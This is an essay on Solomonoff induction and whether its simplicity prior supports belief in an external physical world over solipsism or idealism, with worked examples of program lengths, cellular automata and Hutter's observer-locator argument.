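# Solomonoff induction and the external world: must a prior favour physical explanations of sense data?

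## How Solomonoff induction predicts sense data

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and combines their predictions according to those weights. Applied to a person's whole stream of experience, it favours short programs that reproduce that experience. Its definition does not mention matter, space or other people. Does it still lead to belief in a physical world, and if not, should that belief be built in?

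Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian method. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any evidence, and revises those probabilities after each observation. The rules of probability determine how to revise them, but not which prior to start with. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the usual Bayesian position as modest, since it holds that an inductive inference is justified only relative to some prior and that no prior is universal. Solomonoff's advocates claim more. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that his prior is universal and that it solves the problem of induction. If they are right, everyone has reason to believe whatever the prior favours, and that would include an external world.

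### Experience as a string of bits

The method works on 0s and 1s, so someone has to encode experience first. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue that introduces the method, starts with a robot that has a webcam. Each frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 32 bits each, about 66 million bits, and 60 frames a second make roughly 4 billion bits a second. For a human eye, the dialogue gives a rough figure of 100 million bits a second from the retina, which early visual processing cuts to about 1 million. The string for a whole life would include all the visual data from birth or before, along with sound and touch. Here, "sense data" means the encoded string and implies no theory of perception.

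These bits come unsorted, with no labels for sunrises or faces, so a question about the world has to be restated as a question about future bits. The dialogue's example is whether Canada will invade the United States. This becomes the probability that, at some point in the next 300 million seconds, the string will encode a news page with a headline reporting the invasion. The method therefore forecasts how the headline will look, and whether Canada exists outside the data is a separate question.

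### Programs, weights and a vote

In the simplest version of the method, a hypothesis is a program for a universal machine, which can run any program. The machine reads the program as a string of bits, prints its output one bit at a time, and never changes a bit it has printed. No program may be the beginning of another (if 0111 is a program, 01110 is not), which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1.

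A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the probability that someone tossing a coin for each bit would write that program. These weights are the Solomonoff prior. Rathmanner and Hutter derive them from indifference, by giving equal weight to every string of some large length ℓ. A program of L bits begins 2^(ℓ−L) of those strings, which all produce the same output because the bits after the program have no effect. The program's share of the 2^ℓ strings is therefore 2^(−L). They take this to justify Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations.

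The derivation depends on the choice of machine, because the same string can do different things on different machines. The Arbital dialogue gives a weaker argument that doesn't involve a machine. At most 100 rival hypotheses can each have a probability of 1% or more, so the probabilities must shrink towards zero along any infinite list of increasingly complicated hypotheses. This gives some preference for simplicity in the long run, but it doesn't show that the probability should halve with each extra bit.

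A small invented case shows the vote at work. Suppose the machine had only four programs.

| Program | What it prints | Length | Weight | First eight bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 01010101 |
| B | 01 three times, then 1 for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 01010111 |
| C | 0 for ever | 7 bits | 1/128 | 00000000 |
| D | 01010100 over and over | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 01010100 |

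In units of 1/65,536, the weights of A, B, C and D are 64, 4, 512 and 1, which add up to 581. C starts with 88% of the total because it is the shortest. The first observation is 0, which all four programs print, and the predictor gives 88% to another 0. The second observation is 1, which eliminates C and leaves weights of 64, 4 and 1. The next four bits are 0101, which all three remaining programs predict. For the seventh bit, A and D predict 0 and B predicts 1, so the probability of 0 is 65/69, or 94%. The bit is 0, which eliminates B. The predictor then gives 64/65, or 98.5%, to a 1 as the eighth bit, since only D predicts 0. The remaining programs' weights stay fixed throughout, but their shares of the total grow as other programs are eliminated.

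Webcam footage contains dust specks and sensor noise, and no short program prints it exactly. A second form of the method therefore uses hypotheses that assign probabilities to strings. Write ν(x) for the probability that hypothesis ν gives to data beginning with the string x; the hypothesis of a fair coin, for instance, gives 1/32 to every string of five bits. Write K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that computes ν, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The overall probability of x is then

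M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all computable hypotheses ν. (Strictly, it runs over a slightly wider class, whose probabilities a program can approach from below and which may add up to less than 1.) To predict, one divides: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. Roughly speaking, a mixture of deterministic programs already yields probabilities, as the four programs above yielded 94%.

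### How good the predictions are

Suppose that some computable hypothesis μ really does generate the data. The sum M(x) contains μ's own term, and none of the other terms is negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Mathematicians say that M dominates μ. Now measure error by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that arrived loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0 for certainty, 1 for an even guess and about 6.6 for a probability of 1%. Probabilities for successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so their losses add. Taking −log₂ of both sides of the inequality gives

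−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

A reasoner who starts from the Solomonoff prior therefore loses at most K(μ) bits more, over a string of any length, than one who knew the true source μ from the start. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the bound in this form, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls dominance "the central ingredient in the convergence proof".

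The same arithmetic applies to the four programs. If A is the source, the predictor's loss is 3.07 bits on the second observation, 0.09 on the seventh, 0.02 on the eighth and zero after that. The total is −log₂(64/581) ≈ 3.18 bits, where 64/581 is A's initial share of the weight. If every possible program were included, the total loss could be at most 10 bits, the length of A.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, stay below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the expected squared difference must shrink towards zero as the string grows. In practical terms, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) puts it, prediction succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program behind it.

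The Arbital dialogue illustrates how large K(μ) could be in a realistic case by comparing Solomonoff induction with a human infant, supposing that the infant's innate wiring takes 75 megabytes of code. The infant can then out-predict Solomonoff induction by at most 75 megabytes of log loss, or 600 million bits, however long the comparison runs. Much of the loss can occur very early. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeatedly shows one complicated image, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound allows about a million bits of loss, but nearly all of it occurs during the first showing, because a very short program can produce the rest from the first image.

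All this assumes that the source of the data is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a weak assumption, since every physical system they know of is computable if the machine also has access to random bits. Even if the source is not computable, M still predicts about as well as any computable predictor, after allowing for that predictor's complexity.

The bound does not guarantee a true description of the source. Log loss depends only on the probabilities that a program gives to observations, so two programs that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever else they compute. For example, 20 bits could be added to program A to make it compute a moon's orbit without printing the result. The longer program would start with about a millionth of A's weight and keep that ratio for ever, because both programs give every observation the same probability. Even if the moon is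 real, the odds would remain about a million to one against the program that contains it, relative to A. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the related point that even if program p generated the sequence, a shorter program may compute the same sequence, and the error bound then holds with the shorter length.

The Arbital dialogue discusses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (m + 1)/(m + n + 2) to another 1 after m ones and n zeros. The same short program can be read as a model of a billiard table, where a first ball stops at a random point and each later ball stops to its left or right, or as just a recipe for guessing bits. When one speaker objects that this confuses the map with the territory, the other can answer only that there is a "dualism" between good predictions and the worlds in which they work.

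This does not trouble Rathmanner and Hutter, because for making decisions they care about the predictions and not the models. That is reasonable for weather forecasting, but someone who wants to know whether there is an external world needs more than predictions, because a program that computes a physical world and a program that outputs the same bits without computing one can predict equally well.

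### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and there are infinitely many universal machines. The difference between any two of them has a limit, however. Some program lets machine U imitate machine V; let c be the length of this interpreter. With the interpreter in front of it, any program for V will run on U, so

K_U(ν) ≤ K_V(ν) + c

for every hypothesis ν, with the same c throughout. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant to the loss bound, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the method succeeds in the long run even on terrible machines. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the matching result for the priors themselves: with probability 1, the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate.

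Nothing guarantees that the constant is small, because for any string, however complicated, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude such machines as unnatural, and they suggest that natural machines are those that can interpret one another with short programs. They also concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition and that appealing to the most natural machine would be circular. Neth's example adapts Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", a word that covers green things already observed and blue things not yet observed. On an ordinary machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones. On a "gruesome" machine it is longer, so someone using that machine may well expect a one after ten zeros.

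Whether a finite constant matters to someone with a finite life depends on its size. The Arbital dialogue describes a machine rigged so that a foolish hypothesis, which gives 99% to a 1 every time, takes one bit to encode, while Laplace's rule takes 200. On evenly mixed data, the foolish hypothesis falls behind by more than two bits per observation, so it loses its lead after about 100 observations, or less than two seconds at 60 a second. If every sensible alternative takes at least 2 billion bits to encode, recovery can take up to a billion observations, or a little over six months. If it takes a googol of bits (10^100), the predictions in practice never recover. Eighty years of experience at 1 million bits a second amount to about 2.5 × 10^15 bits. A bound that permits more loss than that is uninformative, because assigning 50% to every bit would also satisfy it.

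The dialogue's answer is that a machine rigged on this scale is visibly absurd. That seems right for constants the size of a googol, but much smaller constants still matter when hypotheses make the same predictions. If two machines can each interpret the other in 100 bits, the odds between a pair of hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2^200 from one machine to the other. If the hypotheses make different predictions, a few hundred bits of good evidence will outweigh that factor. If they make the same predictions, the factor never shrinks. The convergence theorem doesn't help here, because it covers only predictions of the string, not which program produced it. A believer in the external world could therefore always pick a machine on which the program for physics is short, and a sceptic could pick one on which it is not.

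### An ideal that no one can compute

No algorithm computes M exactly, even for a fixed machine. Adding up the weights would require knowing which programs eventually print the observed string. A program that has not printed it yet may still do so, and no general procedure can settle every such case. A real computer can stop the search after a set time and use the programs found by then. Solomonoff thought of the method as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approach.

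Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot appeal to both convergence and computable approximations. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to build a sequence that defeats any computable predictor that obeys the axioms of probability. Each bit is 1 if the predictor's probability for a 1 is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A program can follow this rule, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives more than one half to the bit that comes, and its probability for the whole sequence is zero. M gives no computable sequence a probability of zero, but every computable approximation to M does this to some computable sequence, and two approximations can do it to different ones. The approximations are therefore not guaranteed to converge, and shared evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement.

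One possible solution is to hold the uncomputable prior as one's actual opinion and use approximations only to calculate and report it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can do this, because it can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. The doubt seems fair, and it counts against the method as practical advice. But M is still a definite mathematical object once we fix the machine, so there is a fact about which programs get most of the weight.

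## What makes a hypothesis physical or non-physical

The probability that Solomonoff induction gives to an external world depends on which programs count as computing one. Write x for the sense data so far and |p| for the length of a program p in bits. The natural definition is

P(physical | x) = (sum of 2^(−|p|) over physical programs that print x) ÷ (sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs that print x).

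The choice of machine determines the bottom sum. The top sum also requires a list of the physical programs, which the method does not supply.

Here, a physical hypothesis is a program that computes the states of a law-governed world and outputs what an observer in that world observes. A non-physical hypothesis outputs the same observations without computing such a world. An external world consists of things that exist and change whether or not anyone observes them.

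### Five ways to print the same bits

Suppose the observations repeat the pattern 110000, like a light that is on for two moments and then off for four. Very different programs can print this sequence.

| Kind of program | How it prints the bits | Physical? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim list | Stores every bit and copies it out | No |
| Regularity among experiences | Prints two 1s, then four 0s, then starts again | No |
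| World with an observer | Computes a swinging pendulum and prints 1 when the bob is to the right of centre | Yes |
| Mind that produces experiences | Computes a mind whose mood rises and falls, and prints 1 when the mood is good | Borderline |
| No readable parts | Writes out the fraction 16/21 in binary | Depends on what "computes" means |

A verbatim list of the data is as long as the data, so it has almost no weight. It is also useless for prediction, because for every list that continues with a 0, an equally long one continues with a 1, and their predictions cancel out.

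A regularity among experiences links observations directly to later ones. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) explores an extreme version of this idea, in which the only fundamental law is that algorithmic probability (the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives to data) determines what an observer sees next. The laws of physics, and even the appearance of an objective external world, would be consequences of induction. This proposal is non-physical on the definition used here because its basic law does not refer to a world.

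The pendulum program keeps two numbers, a position q and a velocity v, which start at 0 and 1. At each step it adds v to q, subtracts the new q from v, and prints 1 if q is positive and 0 otherwise. The positions run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeat, so the program prints 110000 over and over. The update rule is the law of this world. The print instruction contains a locator, which specifies where in the world to look, and a bridge rule, which turns the physical state there into an observation. The bob keeps moving during the four 0s, so the program computes changes that the observations don't show.

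Some hypotheses are borderline because they contain physical laws but little or no external world. One program might use the ordinary laws of biology to compute a single brain and nothing outside it, feeding the brain nerve signals from a stored list. Another might compute only the objects in view and stop computing each one when the observer looks away. A program that computes a larger world, in which a computer simulates ours, is almost certainly physical, because it has laws, an observer and plenty of unobserved activity.

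Whether a mind or deity counts as physical depends on how it works. If its states follow fixed rules and the program reads our experiences off those states, the hypothesis has the same structure as a physical one. If the deity chooses each experience freely, with no rule behind the choices, the program has to store every choice, so it is again a verbatim list. This length is easy to miss in English, because "a god wills it" is short only for listeners who already know what a god and a will are. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests that every language has some such bias. English favours minds and agents, while Turing machines, a simple kind of universal machine, favour cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by local rules. The commenter also wonders how many bits a Turing machine would need for Maxwell's equations, which involve continuous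 fields. The relative weight of gods and physics therefore depends partly on the choice of machine.

The fraction program is the hardest to classify. It starts with 16 and repeatedly doubles its number. If the result is at least 21, it prints 1 and subtracts 21; otherwise it prints 0. The numbers run 11, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then repeat. The program doesn't look like a pendulum, but a six-entry dictionary would translate each number into a position and a velocity of the bob. If any dictionary is acceptable, the fraction program computes the pendulum, and so does every program that cycles through six different states, including one that just counts its place in 110000. The definition would then exclude almost nothing.

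One remedy is to count a program as computing a world only if a short rule can recover a great many of the world's states from the program's run. The six-entry dictionary fails this test because it is as long as the history it recovers. If a short rule could recover the Moon's position at any date from some program's run, it would be hard to deny that the program computed the Moon. But someone still has to decide how short the rule must be, so the boundary remains vague.

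The shortest programs may be the hardest to judge as physical or non-physical. Commenting on the 2021 republication of Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue, *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, gjm notes that one program may be shorter than another only because someone has optimised it more, in ways that have little to do with the theory it embodies. gjm proposes comparing programs after making each as small as possible. That is a fair way to compare lengths, but a theory may be hardest to recognise in its smallest program.

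### Whether the method implies solipsism

Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind or experience exists. Doefevmil's blog post *Solomonoff's solipsism* claims that Solomonoff induction assigns zero probability to solipsism being false, which would make the classification above unnecessary. According to the post, every hypothesis is a one-dimensional sequence of states, each with exactly one successor, except perhaps the last. The post adds that a sequence that ends is always more complex than one that continues, which makes "some kind of solipsistic afterlife quite probable".

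Commenters replied that this confuses the sequence a model predicts with the model itself. One describes a model that contains general laws, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with particular sense organs. At a given moment, it may predict only that the next bit is 0 with probability 0.9. Another describes a model of an eternal universe which predicts that the data will soon stop because the camera supplying them is about to fail. These models take many bits to specify, so their weight is small but not zero.

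Doefevmil then limited the claim to deterministic computation. The claim still fails because, as a commenter pointed out, deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines can compute the same functions. The pendulum program is deterministic, so each of its states has one successor, but each state records both a position and a velocity. A state could also record the positions of a million pendulums. Computing tomorrow's weather one step at a time does not require the weather to be one-dimensional.

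Doefevmil made a better point in reply, that the larger reality is an add-on absent from the original method. This is true of the form of the method that uses probabilities. In Sterkenburg's account, each hypothesis is a probability measure, which corresponds to a rule for predicting the next bit. Such a measure has no internal workings. The pendulum program, the fraction program and the program that repeats 110000 give the same probabilities to every string, so they all express a single hypothesis, whose weight depends only on its shortest program. In this form of the method, the probability of a physical world is undefined rather than zero. Giving it a value requires treating the programs as separate hypotheses and looking at how they work.

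Sterkenburg also shows that the mixture is equivalent to pooling forecasters by averaging their predictions and shifting weight towards those that have done well. The bound on log loss holds relative to each forecaster in the pool, whatever produced the data, so someone could rely on it without believing that any of the forecasters describes the world.

### Whether programs are statements about reality

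*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks what the method implies about questions such as whether we live in a universe that has no creator and runs on physics. A sceptic can answer that it implies nothing, because a program is not a statement. Its instructions only tell a machine how to operate on its own memory, for example by adding two numbers and storing the result. A variable named MASS could be renamed XQ7 and the program would run identically. The arithmetic doesn't identify a subject either, since a weight on a spring and the charge in a simple electric circuit obey the same equation, so one program can serve for both. On this view, Solomonoff induction supports only instrumentalism, which treats a theory as a tool for predicting observations, and a program's weight has no bearing on whether anything it seems to describe exists.

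Programs and theories do not correspond one to one. Martins (2017), in *Don't choose theories*, points out that a theory with random components corresponds to many programs, because each setting of a random-number generator gives a different one. Measurement error has the same effect on deterministic theories. There is also no reason to expect every program to translate into a reasonable theory. If two theories share their final equations, a program that contains only those equations may correspond to both, although programs that derive the equations from each theory's axioms would differ. The probability of a theory is therefore a sum over programs, and someone has to decide which programs to include.

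Realists can best answer by conceding that a program, like a map or an equation, is not a claim about the world until someone specifies what it stands for. Nobody could work out from F = ma alone that m is mass. Realists therefore add the claim that the process producing these observations has the same structure as the computation. For the pendulum program, this means that something passes through a cycle of six states, related as the rule specifies, and that the light depends on one of its quantities. That claim is true or false, so it can have a probability.

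This answer shows that a realist can use Solomonoff induction, but not that the method itself supports realism. If someone had produced our observations by feeding coin tosses into the machine, each program's weight would be the actual chance that the tosses spelled out that program. Otherwise, treating 2^(−L) as the probability that reality has a certain structure is a further assumption. The log-loss theorems do not support this assumption, because they concern only prediction.

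A commenter on *A simple sketch of how realism became unpopular* asks whether an AI should be designed to model things that exist independently of it or to model its own perceptions. The commenter says this depends on which reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for the AI, the designer wants it to have. A designer who wants to reward states of the world has to find the world in the AI's model, whereas one who wants to reward certain inputs does not. This is a practical reason to read programs as descriptions of a world, but it is not evidence that the descriptions are true.

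### One program under two descriptions

Even if a program describes a structure, it doesn't specify what has that structure. Suppose one programmer labels q and v as the position and velocity of a particle, while another labels them as two ideas in a mind and calls the updating rule a law of thought. These labels aren't part of the program the machine runs, so the string of bits is the same in both cases, as are its length, weight and predictions.

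The argument also applies to a program for the whole of physics. Its variables can stand for particles, which fits materialism (the view that everything is fundamentally material), or for ideas, which fits idealism (the view that reality is fundamentally mental or consists of experience). The Solomonoff prior therefore favours neither materialism nor an idealism with the same laws.

This case is harder than the unseen moon, where the two programs had different lengths and the prior gave odds between them. Materialism and lawful idealism share one program, so no choice of machine can separate them. The prior assigns a weight to that program but provides no rule for dividing the weight between the two interpretations, so it doesn't follow that each has a probability of one half.

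Philosophers have reached a similar position without computer science. Chalmers's *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem* describes a train of thought in which science reveals at most the structure of matter, not its underlying nature, which leaves room to speculate that this nature involves consciousness.

The blog post *solipsism is underrated* argues that materialism has trouble explaining consciousness, while solipsism has trouble explaining why observations are so orderly and why other people seem so like oneself. One commenter replied that a solipsist still has to predict observations and would presumably arrive at the same laws, including an idealist version of quantum mechanics, so the two views would differ only in what they call the basic stuff and in whether they say that external things exist. The commenter thought it slightly more elegant to assume that things exist if we have to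 model them as if they did. The post's author largely accepted this, and suggested that solipsism with structured observations might be about as complex as materialism in which matter can produce experience.

Another commenter objected that even if the smallest set of rules for predicting experience is equally complex under idealism and materialism, their ontologies, or accounts of what fundamentally exists, need not be. The commenter argued that idealism has the simpler ontology because it takes mentality as fundamental, whereas materialism treats it as a complex mechanism. In the commenter's view, people also confuse these two kinds of complexity when they compare interpretations of quantum mechanics.

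The commenter is right to separate the two kinds of simplicity, since relabelling changes the ontology but not the length of the program. The conclusion about idealism is weaker. The post counts one basic kind of thing on each side, matter or mind, so the two views are equally simple by that count. Idealism is simpler only if a mind counts as simple because it is basic, but a mind whose ideas follow all the laws of physics has as much regularity as matter does. The earlier remark about elegance has the same problem, because it also expresses a preference that program length cannot measure. Anyone who wants to rely on the conclusion or the remark would need a second prior, over interpretations of programs.

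Relabelling does not help a version of solipsism that has no laws. Another commenter on the post noted that if solipsism were true, one could experience anything, and orderly experiences are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If "only my mind exists" leaves every stream of n bits equally likely, it gives the actual one a probability of 2^(−n). A solipsist can raise that probability by adding laws, but each law adds bits to the program, just as it does for a materialist.

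A restricted prior gives zero weight to every non-physical hypothesis, so it can exclude a verbatim list of experiences or a bare regularity among them. However, it cannot exclude a version of idealism that includes the laws of physics, because the idealist and the materialist use the same program.

### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel's dilemma, named after the philosopher Carl Hempel, makes it hard to exclude idealism by defining "physical" in terms of physics. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, the claim that the world is physical is probably false, because physicists expect to revise their theories. If it means whatever a finished physics would describe, the claim has no known content, because nobody knows what that physics would include, and it might include minds.

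Restricting a prior to physical hypotheses causes trouble whether "physical" refers to today's physics or to a finished physics. Suppose that someone in 1850 had given zero weight to everything except Newtonian particles. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so this person could never have come to believe quantum mechanics, and would have had to explain the experiments that support it with more and more contrived arrangements of particles. A prior restricted to today's physics risks the same mistake. Restricting it to finished physics instead would avoid the mistake, but nobody can write that prior down, because nobody can check a program against an unknown theory.

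The definition used here avoids Hempel's dilemma because it does not mention particles or fields. It requires states, laws and an observer, so it includes Newtonian worlds, quantum worlds and worlds that no physicist has thought of. It also includes a mind that runs on fixed laws, which many people would not call physical. A common reply to Hempel is to define the physical as whatever is not fundamentally mental. That gives materialism a definite meaning whatever physicists discover, but it does not help to sort programs, because a program does not specify whether its variables are mental.

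## Why laws plus a location may be the shortest program

Physical hypotheses compete with every other program that prints the same sense data, and the shortest programs get most of the weight. The usual case for an external world is therefore that assuming one gives a shorter program. A lifetime of sense data takes an enormous number of bits, while the laws of physics fit on a few pages. A program that runs the laws and then outputs what happens at one place should be far shorter than a list of everything observed there.

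The computer scientist Hal Finney put this argument to a mailing list in *UD + ASSA* (2005). He applied it to observer-moments, which *Summary of UDASSA* defines as units of experience so short that nothing perceptibly changes within them. A program can produce an observer-moment by storing all the information in it. Finney strongly suspected, however, that most of the weight goes to programs with two parts, one that creates a universe in which observers evolve and another that selects an observer for output. He thought each part could be small by comparison. A few days later, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), he called it his "guess" that no other program so short could produce the same observer-moment.

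The Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal, illustrates the saving. To draw it, a computer takes each point c of the plane, starts from zero, and repeatedly squares its current number and adds c. It colours the point black if the numbers stay within bounds. This takes a few lines of code. Storing an image of one intricate region as a million black or white pixels takes a million bits, whereas the code, the region's coordinates and the magnification might take a thousand or two. If the region is solid black, however, an instruction to print a million black pixels is shorter still. Computing the fractal gives a shorter program only when the region is large and intricate.

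Sense data seem to contain the right kind of intricacy, because scientists have extracted laws from them. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) describes a hypothetical record of the layer within a kilometre of sea level, divided into roughly 10^45 cubes a billionth of a metre wide, with a couple of bits about the material in each. According to the paper, it is reasonable to expect that the laws of physics and the relevant facts about the Big Bang could in principle be derived from this record. The record could not be compressed to the length of the laws, because it would also reflect countless chance events. But a list would have to store repeatedly every regularity that the laws capture.

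### A world made of cells

We can calculate exactly in a small invented world, such as a cellular automaton made of an endless row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits, one for each pattern, specify the whole law. Under the law called Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if the pattern is 100, 011, 010 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0.

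The world starts with a single 1. An observer sits at one of the 1,024 cells around the middle and records its value at 1,000 successive steps, which gives one column of the world's history. The middle column begins 1101110011 and looks much like a series of coin tosses, so someone who did not know the law would probably just store every bit.

A list of the record costs about 1,000 bits. The alternative program needs 8 bits for the law and 10 for the locator, since 2^10 is 1,024. Let the instructions that run the row and print the chosen column take another 70 bits. That figure is a stipulation, because the true one depends on the machine. The total is 88 bits, so the odds in favour of the world program are

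2^(−88) ÷ 2^(−1,000) = 2^912,

or about 10^274 to 1. Even if the overhead were 700 bits, the odds would be nearly 10^85 to 1. The record as a whole also becomes far more probable. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes, the Solomonoff prior gives a high probability to strings that compress well. This record gets at least 2^(−88), while a typical string of 1,000 bits gets something near 2^(−1,000).

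The list grows by one bit with each observation, while the world program stays the same length. The list is therefore shorter only for records of fewer than 88 bits. By the 108th observation, the list is 20 bits longer, so the prior gives the world program about a million times as much weight.

Real sensors make mistakes, so suppose that the observer's sensor misreads the cell 1% of the time, at random. The world program's output no longer matches the record exactly, so corrections must be added. Ruffini (2009), in *Reality as simplicity*, describes compression in general as keeping a model together with a file of the differences between the model and the data, and says that a good model leaves a file that is mostly zeros and easy to compress. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the exact length of the corrections, which is the theory's log loss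 on the observations. Each correct reading adds 0.0145 bits and each misreading adds 6.64 bits, so 990 correct readings and 10 misreadings require about 81 bits of corrections.

| Sensor's error rate | Bits for corrections | Length of world program | Lead over the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 88 | 912 bits |
| 1% | 81 | 169 | 831 bits |
| 10% | 469 | 557 | 443 bits |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,088 | −88 bits |

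These figures ignore the few bits needed to state the error rate. At a 1% error rate, the odds are still about 10^250 to 1. At 50%, the readings carry no information about the cell, and the list is the shorter program. The argument therefore holds even with a lot of noise, as long as the laws make some real difference to what the observer should expect.

### The price of an address

Hutter proposes comparing theories of everything, which describe the whole universe, by adding up the lengths of the initial conditions, the laws, and the information that locates the observer. Formally, a program q computes the universe, and a second program s takes that universe as input and extracts the observations. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, one should choose the pair with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s) and use it to predict.

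He offers rough figures for our universe. The standard model of particle physics together with gravity might take a program of 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and he conjectures that the shortest version is perhaps a tenth of that. If about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, numbering them in order of creation locates the Sun in 75 bits. Three more bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111. Coordinates would take more bits, but not many more. A region the size of a brain is about one part in 10^83 of the visible universe, so specifying one takes roughly 280 bits, and specifying one second out of 14 billion years takes about 60. At a million bits a second, 160,000 bits is less than a fifth of a second of vision.

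These figures leave out two sources of extra length. A number that picks out a person doesn't specify which physical changes in that person count as a 1 or a 0, so the program also needs a bridge rule. Quantum events also appear to be random, and Hutter acknowledges that this adds a huge number of bits to every modern theory. This weakens the case for laws plus a location less than it might seem to, because the added length depends only on the probability of the observations. Chance events that leave no trace in the data add no bits, and a program that simply lists the data also has to store the effects of those that do.

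A more complicated locator can make the whole program shorter if it allows simpler laws. Hutter imagines comparing the Earth-centred and Sun-centred models on the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Sun-centred model needs an extra coordinate transformation, since the tables record the sky as seen from a moving Earth. If both models were equally accurate, the Sun-centred one would be preferred only if its simpler description of the planets saved more bits than the transformation added. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system gives each of the five planets known at the time a circle tied to the period of one year. The Sun-centred model accounts for all five circles with a single yearly orbit of the Earth.

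Including the locator in the program's length also removes the apparent advantage of a universe that contains every possible stream of sense data. A tiny program can write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on in one endless string, which contains every finite sequence of bits. But the program must also specify where the observer's data appear in the string. The sequence 1011, for example, is the eleventh number, and eleven in binary is 1011, so the address is the sequence itself. Locating 1,000 bits of sense data this way takes about 1,000 bits plus the counting program, slightly more than a program that just lists the data.

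A better addressing system can't solve the problem in general. There are 2^1,000 sequences of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^k addresses shorter than k bits, so nearly all the sequences need addresses of almost 1,000 bits. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) regards the resulting lack of predictive power as a fatal flaw in multiverse theories, and takes Hutter's localisation of the observer as the remedy. Under this remedy, a multiverse that runs all possible programs does about as well as our universe alone. Locating our universe in it means specifying the program q that computes it, so the total is only a constant longer than q and s.

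Finney worried about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe splits at every quantum event. The number of branches grows exponentially, and he feared that the address of one branch would be so long that such a universe would contribute essentially nothing to an observer's weight. One solution he considered was that many-worlds is false and a short program generates quantum randomness, which would make all of history since the Big Bang predetermined, but he found none of his solutions very attractive. A milder answer is that the locator could specify only the chance outcomes that show up in the data, rather than an exact branch. This would take about as many bits as Hutter counts for randomness. It is uncertain whether a short program can pick out branches this way.

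Hutter lists an objective world among his assumptions, but he also suggests that one might instead treat a non-trivial q in the best pair as evidence for an objective reality. The suggestion is attractive because the method allows a trivial q. A blank universe with an s that prints the observations is a legitimate pair, and it loses only if it is longer. However, the boundary between q and s can move. A pair whose s ignores its input, computes the universe internally and then reads off the observations is only a few bits longer than the original pair. On some machines it may even be shorter, which would make q trivial although the program still computes a world. It is therefore better to ask whether the whole program computes a world, wherever the code for it sits.

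### Galaxies, photons and other things out of reach

Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* argues that Solomonoff induction counts the length of a program's code, not the memory or time needed to run it. A universe with 10^22 stars can therefore be a simple explanation of what one person sees. If the code already describes how quarks behave, another billion galaxies require more memory but no more code, so they do not reduce the theory's weight.

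Yudkowsky adds that if the predictions depend on the exact starting positions of the quarks, those positions do count towards the program's length. In the world of cells, the endless row takes few bits to describe because it starts with a single 1. A record of 1,000 steps depends on the starting values of 1,999 cells, so if those values had no pattern, a program that stored them all would be about twice as long as the record. The description can be short only if the row's initial state is simple, or if the theory treats that state as random and encodes only the effects that appear in the record. Finney accordingly predicted that our universe's initial conditions, as well as its laws, should have a short program.

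A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the program must also specify our location, and that a larger universe needs a longer address. This is right, but the address grows only with the logarithm of the universe's size. A universe a thousand times larger adds about 10 bits, which amounts to odds of 1,000 to 1 against it if nothing else distinguishes the theories. Finney concluded that the universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for humans to exist. The longer address is a weak reason to reject distant galaxies, though, because a theory without them must specify where the universe stops and what happens at the edge, which can easily take more than 10 bits.

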